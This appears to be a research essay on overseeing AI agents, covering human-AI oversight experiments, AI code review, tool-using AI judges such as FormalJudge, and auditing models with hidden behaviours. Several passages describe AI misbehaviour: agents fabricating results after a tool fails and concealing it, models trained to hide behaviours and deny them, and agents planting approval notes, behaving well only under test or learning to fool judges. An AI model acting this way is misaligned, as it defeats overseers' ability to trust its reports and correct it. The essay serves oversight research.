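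*How To Guide Your Learner* reports that DAgger can replace the H² in the bound with μH, where μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if an expert takes over afterwards. For a calculator, μ is about one step. For a command that deletes files, μ can be as large as H, and then DAgger has no advantage. This is consistent with the finding in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that DAgger can't beat plain imitation in the worst case. Many practical studies report benefits from DAgger, but according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), they typically don't isolate the cause. Students therefore need to make their irreversible mistakes in a simulation, where A⁺ can label them before they do harm.

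Training an agent on its own failures has also helped with refusals. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that this cut compliance with harmful requests from 64–78%, depending on the type of harm, to 9–16%. It was less effective against prompt injection attacks, which succeeded 77–88% of the time before the training and 50–59% afterwards.

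A⁺ can also keep checking the student at work, but it is too slow to check everything. Suppose the student misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and A⁺ checks a random 2% of tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the student misbehaves about ten times, and the chance that A⁺ sees at least one of these is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A⁺ would do better to check every irreversible call before it runs and use random samples for the rest.

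The checker may also share the student's faults, because in the next round of amplification A⁺ works with copies of the student. If the student has picked up a tendency to delete things, those copies may fail to flag a deletion. A checker built on a different base model is less likely to have the same tendency, though Dixit's results show that traits can transfer between model families. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, which could expose such a tendency before the student becomes part of its own overseer.

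## Giving human overseers search, code and AI assistants

Christiano's human overseer, H, is a person plus their tools, so a person who trains an agent to use a search engine or a code interpreter should have the same tools. Otherwise, even a weak agent can use its tools to do things the overseer can't check.

### Finding out what the agent did

Suppose an agent with a browser and a code interpreter reports that a bus company lost £2.3 million last year. An overseer who sees only the report can judge whether it is clear and plausible. A log of the agent's tool calls shows which of the company's accounts the agent opened and what code it ran. To check the figure, the overseer also has to read those accounts, rerun the code and search for anything the agent missed, such as a later correction by the company.

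An overseer who can't check a figure will give it the same score whether the agent looked it up or made it up, so training gives the agent no reason to look anything up.

Having the same tools as the agent is only a minimum, because an overseer who repeats the agent's search may find the same outdated page.

### Where equal tools fall short

Agents work much faster than people. If an agent makes 400 tool calls in ten minutes and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reading them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. The reviewer could check 20 calls in ten minutes, but if only one of the 400 is wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 5% chance of including it.

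Tools also don't supply the expertise to use them well. An overseer with access to every court judgment may not know which one overturned the rule the agent relied on, or that such a judgment might exist.

Actions that change the world cause a different problem, because nobody can rerun them. If an agent sells a company van for £9,000, the overseer can't repeat the sale to see whether the buyer would have paid more. The overseer has to check the sale before the agent agrees to it, or rely on records made at the time, including copies of the pages the agent saw.

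Optimists think good tools can close most of these gaps. An assistant can read the 400 calls, pick out the suspicious ones and explain the law. Pessimists expect people to rely on the assistant so heavily that their approval adds nothing to the assistant's. Experiments can test both views only if someone knows the right answers to the test cases.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a way to test whether a certain kind of help lets people oversee an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants work with the model, without help from the experts, and researchers use the experts' answers to score the results. If participants with a certain kind of help can match the experts, the same help might work on tasks that no expert can judge.

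Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues published an influential test of it in 2022. Their participants chatted with a language model while answering questions from two datasets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and QuALITY asks about long stories, which participants did not have time to read in full. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

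Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A later replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference.

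A much simpler strategy could explain the MMLU results, in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose a participant knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the participant knows the answer. Their scores are then:

- participant alone: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%
- model alone: 70%
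- both together: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%

The participant and the model do better together than either does alone, although the participant never examines the model's reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the participant knows, which is when oversight matters most.

The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if cross-examination helped. But the 2022 result is no longer good evidence that ordinary people can find a model's errors by questioning it.

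### When research confirms a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a participant who always accepted its answer would score 75%.

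In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. According to the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%. The others scored 69%, which was significantly worse than the model alone.

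Reading both arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one when asked directly. In 40 of these, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

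The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. The 106 participants, all UK freelancers, each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They were told that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

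Participants with these research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. About 1,700 hours of research produced no better results than accepting every answer would have. The extra help made performance significantly worse among the first 67 participants, but not among the remaining 39.

For the 12 problems GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the research questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

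Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume a machine is right and overlook evidence against it.

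Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time but never casts doubt on a right one. If the research turns up no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81%

However, average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57% (0.7 × 81%), because research would expose 30% of them. In the experiment it rose, so either participants gave too much weight to finding nothing, or what they found was misleading. Their research had some value, since they became more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

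The participants were not experts, the model dates from 2023, and the help was simple. Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little from their results about stronger methods, such as a debate over several turns. But any form of assisted oversight should have to do better than their baseline of simply accepting the model's answer.

### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), did pass it, by asking people to judge only the cases where the AI was unsure. The researchers call their goal "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI that may be more capable than they are. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence by a three-person vote.

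The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for evidence on each claim.
3. Select relevant quotations from the results.
4. Explain what the evidence shows about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence. For example, if 30 of 40 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 75%. Verdicts with higher confidence were generally correct more often.

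The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI assistant, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several of them did better but still fell short of the AI. The picture changed on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. There the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority of people. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to

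87.7 + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 89.3%

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could help people with the difficult sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. They tested nine ways of showing people its work and compared each with giving no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows how often individual raters were right. Separate results for the sentences the AI got right and those it got wrong show whether people trusted it when they should.

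| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row. When people saw the AI's explanation and verdicts, they did best on the sentences it had judged correctly and much worse than unassisted people on the rest. This over-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit. With only search results and quotations, people did better on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and slightly better on those it got wrong, though the second improvement could be due to chance.

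Search results without the selected quotations made little difference, so the selection itself was useful. Another version showed two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. People who saw both didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the explanation and verdicts.

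The best result came when people with search results and quotations voted on the difficult sentences and the AI handled the rest. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, 3.6 percentage points above the AI alone. But some of these people had taken part in earlier rounds, and practice may have helped them as much as the quotations did.

A later round supports this suspicion. Raters without assistance judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, slightly more than the earlier group had with quotations, and quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3% when people had no assistance and 90.5% when they had quotations.

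The evidence for dividing the work is stronger than the evidence for assisting people. Even the result on dividing the work needs repeating on new data, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. Every form of assistance also made people take longer over each sentence, so it did not ease the shortage of time.

### Reviewing code that AI writes

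Software companies have already had to oversee far more AI work than their staff used to produce. Developers usually propose each change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

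*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The output figures below cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
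| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a reversal requires someone to notice a problem, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. The measures also miss faults that take months to appear and code that is hard to maintain.

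The share of pull requests that received a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, which implies that the number with comments rose by about two-thirds. Over the same period, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

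A person who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, but the record doesn't show whether they did. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from a person's first review to merging, so people weren't approving all of them without scrutiny.

Open-source projects show a similar decline in comments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the overall early-2024 rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, the same share as before, so they seem to have given each line less attention rather than skipping reviews.

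Other studies of open-source code give mixed results on how closely people review changes made with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person and an AI together received no review or comment from others. Contributors with little previous stake in a project had their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, although all five agents' work was merged faster. Reviewers may look harder at changes an agent submits under its own name than at changes a colleague submits after using AI.

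Comments are only a rough measure of attention, but some AI researchers say they no longer read much code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Help or dependence

The optimistic view has the most support where people bring something the AI lacks. In the fact-checking study, people were better than the AI at judging the sentences it was unsure about, and at first its quotations helped them further. In Recchia and colleagues' study, some participants found contradictions by questioning the model. A review of 106 experiments, which both groups of researchers cite, found a similar pattern. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

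The pessimistic view is more convincing where the AI gives people a conclusion they can't judge for themselves. People accepted wrong answers from GPT-4 even after 20 minutes of research, and the fact-checker's verdicts misled people who would have done better without them. The company's code reviewers depended on AI for a different reason. They had access to the code and probably knew how to read it, but they didn't have time to read it all, so AI reviewers took over much of the work.

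These results suggest showing overseers an assistant's sources before its verdict, or withholding the verdict. This has little downside and prevents some over-reliance, but it probably won't be enough as models improve, because people will outperform the AI in fewer cases.

Dividing the work by confidence has a more serious weakness as a safety measure, because it only catches cases where the AI is unsure. That works for honest mistakes, but if an AI gave the same false verdict in all 50 runs, its confidence would be 100% and no person would see the case. Overseers therefore also need to check some high-confidence cases at random.

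Someone also has to check whether the overseers still understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral exam in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without help from an AI. If they can't, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until they can. If a quarter of projects would fail the exam, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if only 5% would fail.

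No company has tried these audits, and they would take up time that reviewers already lack, but they could slow the loss of expertise. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Overseers who use an assistant to save time may likewise become less able to catch its mistakes.

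## AI judges that run code and inspect the environment

People don't have time to read everything agents produce, so developers often have a language model judge the work. A plain AI judge reads the agent's answer or a transcript of what it did, then gives a verdict. If the judge has tools, it can also check facts on the web, run the agent's code or open the files the agent created.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked for the release date of the latest version of a technical report, which answered 9 August 2025. A judge without a browser replied that it couldn't confirm the date, which was honest but provided no training signal. A judge with a browser opened the report's web page, found that the date was 19 September, and marked the answer wrong.

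Tools help a judge in the same way when the agent's job is to change something. If an agent says it has renamed 40 photographs, a judge without tools can check only whether the commands look right, but a judge with access to the folder can count the renamed files.

### How a judge chooses its tools

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. It has three tools:

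- The fact checker splits a response into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support.
- The code checker sends a program to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run its own tests.
- The maths checker uses the same interpreter, with instructions to check calculations.

A language model first answers fixed questions about each response, such as whether running code would help. If no tool seems useful, the system uses a plain judge's verdict. If tools seem useful for only one of the two responses, it chooses at random between the plain judge and the tools. When the tools are used, a language model reads their results alongside both responses and gives the verdict.

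The table shows how often judges picked the right response. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task and plain judge | Plain | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming, GPT-3.5 with a short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

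On factual answers, a detailed prompt telling the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses produced most of the improvement that the tools did. Writing an answer takes much less work than running dozens of web searches.

On hard programming problems, the judges that couldn't run code did worse than guessing. All the wrong programs came from GPT-4 and all the right ones from an existing benchmark, so the judges may have preferred the style of GPT-4, a related model. Letting the judges run the programs overcame that preference.

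Results on hard maths were mixed. On one set of problems, the judges with tools scored about 56%, and the plain judge with the detailed prompt beat them all. On another set, the judges with tools did better. On simple programming problems, where good plain judges already scored above 97%, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code introduced new errors.

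In nine of the 30 mistakes examined on general tasks, the judge had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes checked the facts in two responses when the better one was a refusal to help with something unsafe. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

### Judges that explore a copy of the environment

AJ-Bench tests judges on 516 records of agents attempting 155 tasks, which involve searching the web, managing files and databases, and using office software. Except in the web search tasks, the system replays the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment and lets the judge explore the result. The judge then decides whether the agent succeeded.

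| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Tools raised the scores of DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini by about 13 points each. DeepSeek with tools beat the best plain judge, Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5 mini with tools did not. The gains varied greatly by task. GPT-5 mini improved from 45 to 76 on PowerPoint tasks but only from 65.5 to 67.3 on databases. In a smaller test, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks from 69.8 to 62.7.

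These scores are less impressive than they look. The published error rates imply that agents succeeded in 58 of the 129 file runs. A judge that approved every run without looking would therefore have an F1 score of

2 × 58 / (58 + 129) ≈ 62%

GPT-5 mini scored 60.4 on these runs without tools and 67.5 with them.

For an overseer, the most important figure is how often the judge approves failed work, because training on its verdicts would reward that work. Tools raised DeepSeek's score on file tasks from 60 to 73, but only because it recognised more of the successful runs. It approved about half of the failed runs with or without tools. On multi-step web searches, it accepted 21% of wrong answers without tools and 36% with them.

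DeepSeek usually used its tools when judging. Most of its mistakes came from misreading what they returned or from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one case, an agent was asked to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder but left one copy of each behind. DeepSeek found those copies and stated the rule the agent had broken, but approved the work because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible".

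Allowing the judge more rounds of tool use raised its scores. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

### FormalJudge: small claims and a solver

A judge can have all the right evidence and still combine it badly, so another approach uses a program to combine it. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model establishes small facts and a solver works out what follows from them. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and requires that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay start on the day of arrival.

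1. A language model breaks the instruction into small questions, such as whether there is a flight, when it arrives and what everything costs.
2. Ordinary code reads the answers from structured data where it can, such as a price field. A language model answers the rest, seeing only the part of the record that each question needs.
3. A language model writes the conditions in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving that code meets its specification.
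4. Z3, an automated solver, checks whether the conditions hold.

The flight costs $450 and the hotel $300. The flight arrives on 16 March, but the hotel booking starts on 15 March. The conditions are:

- total ≤ budget, or 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- flight ⇒ check-in ≥ arrival, or 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

Both must hold, so the system rejects the booking. The verdict is right, but the second condition doesn't match the instruction. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but "≥" would also accept one that started on 20 March and left the traveller without a room for four nights. The solver can't detect this mismatch, for the same reason that a proof checker can't detect whether a theorem matches what its author meant.

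A second case shows how small questions can expose deception. An agent had to read a briefing on media ethics and summarise its three most contentious dilemmas. The tool for opening the file failed, but the agent wrote a polished memo anyway and didn't mention the failure. A plain judge called this honest, and so did one that reasoned step by step. FormalJudge applied the rule

deceptive = tool error ∧ substantial answer ∧ ¬problem disclosed

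and found that all three conditions held.

Zhou and colleagues compared methods on three benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model throughout. Agent-SafetyBench covers unsafe actions, VitaBench covers users' requirements in tasks such as ordering food, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results after a tool fails. The table averages their accuracy figures over seven agents.

| Method | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
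|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Judge that writes Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge also let a 7-billion-parameter model detect deception by a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy of plain judges fell as the agents grew, from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest.

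Zhou and colleagues attribute much of FormalJudge's advantage over the Python judge to mathematical proof. I doubt proof explains the result on Deceivers, because any programming language can evaluate a rule with three true-or-false conditions. FormalJudge also started with 15 small, well-chosen questions and a set of rules for combining the answers, whereas the Python judge had to write its own checks. Those questions probably mattered more than the solver.

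The labels also favour FormalJudge on Deceivers. The researchers broke the tools in half of the runs and expected a run to count as deceptive if the agent then gave a full answer without admitting the problem, which is almost the rule FormalJudge applied. On VitaBench, the labels came from AI models including Claude Opus 4.5, which FormalJudge also used, so the scores partly measure the model's agreement with itself. But the plain judge used the same model, so this doesn't explain why FormalJudge did better.

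A language model still has to turn the instruction into conditions and extract the facts, and Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these two steps. The solver is immune to persuasion because it doesn't use the agent's explanations. Zhou and colleagues describe the system as immune for this reason, but a language model still has to read the agent's final answer to decide whether the agent disclosed a problem.

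### Auditing agents that leave their tools unused

The judges above examine one piece of work at a time. An auditing agent has the more open-ended job of questioning a model to find out what is wrong with it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny them when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

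With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three extra tools made no difference when the agent had to operate them itself:

| Tool | Agent operates it | Helper model operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model continue a piece of raw text | about 35% | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Choose the opening words of the model's answer | about 35% | 51.6% |

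In the last column, a second language model wrote varied inputs, ran them and returned the results to the agent. The tools could reveal hidden behaviours, but the agent used them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where the text-continuation tool was available, the agent never called it. When it could choose the opening words of an answer, it often chose words the tested model would probably have written anyway.

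Tools could also distract the agent. When it could read summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual and pursued suspicions taken from the summaries. Its success rate fell to 30.9%. In some runs, it saw the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. The summaries for one model described enthusiasm that grew throughout each conversation, which the agent mistook for flattery.

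Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model. But no tool, not even the helper, beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and been strongly trained not to confess.

The helper's success supports the case for specialised oversight assistants, which are models trained for one part of an overseer's job. Many of these tasks are harder to do than to check. Finding a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware may take thousands of attempts, but confirming that the code is malicious takes far less work. Developers can therefore reward an assistant automatically for each success and train it on huge amounts of data, without waiting for general-purpose models to become good at oversight.

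This works less well for problems that are also hard to check, such as deliberately poor research. If developers train an agent on the assistant's verdicts, the agent may learn to fool the assistant. Using some assistants for audits but never for training would reduce that risk.

### Who oversees the judge

A judge with tools is an amplified agent, so it has the same weaknesses as other agents with tools. Much of what it reads comes from the agent it is judging. That agent could leave a note in a file that a manager has already approved the work, or write a program that behaves well only when it detects a test. A false web page can mislead the judge as well as the agent. Findeis and colleagues' fact checker, for example, relies on a language model's reading of search results. A second AI judge added to oversee the first could have the same weaknesses.

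The chain of judges can end if each level faces an easier question than the one below it, until a person or a simple program can answer it. For example, whether an agent handled a trip well is a broad question, but it includes narrower ones, such as the arrival date on a ticket, that anyone can check.

A judge with read-only access to files can't change or delete them, even if it obeys a planted instruction, though it may still give the wrong verdict. If it has to run the agent's code, it needs a sandboxed copy of the environment. Copies work best when the environment is stable. Shi and colleagues left out office tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows and searches for fast-changing prices. No copy can reproduce a customer's reply to an email.

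Checkable tools reduce how much the overseer has to take on trust. If a solver combines the facts, a reviewer can focus on whether the facts and conditions are right. But an agent can also optimize for meeting the conditions. Zhou and colleagues showed agents the Dafny code and the conditions they had violated, then let them try again. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. The feedback that helps a well-intentioned agent correct real mistakes can also help an agent with other aims find out what the judge doesn't check.

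Human spot checks can show how often the judge is wrong. They should focus on approvals, because wrong approvals let failed work through. About 40% of DeepSeek's approvals on file tasks were wrong even when it had tools, so a handful of checks would be enough to find a mistake. If only 1% were wrong, a person would have to check about 300 randomly chosen approvals to have a 95% chance of finding one.

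The person also has to recognise the mistake. In Findeis and colleagues' study, human raters comparing the long factual answers chose the more accurate one only 77% of the time, excluding ties, which was worse than the best judges with tools. People may do better with smaller questions, such as whether an extracted date matches the ticket. They can also review the conditions once per kind of task instead of once per run. A careful reader would have a good chance of noticing the "≥" in the hotel rule.
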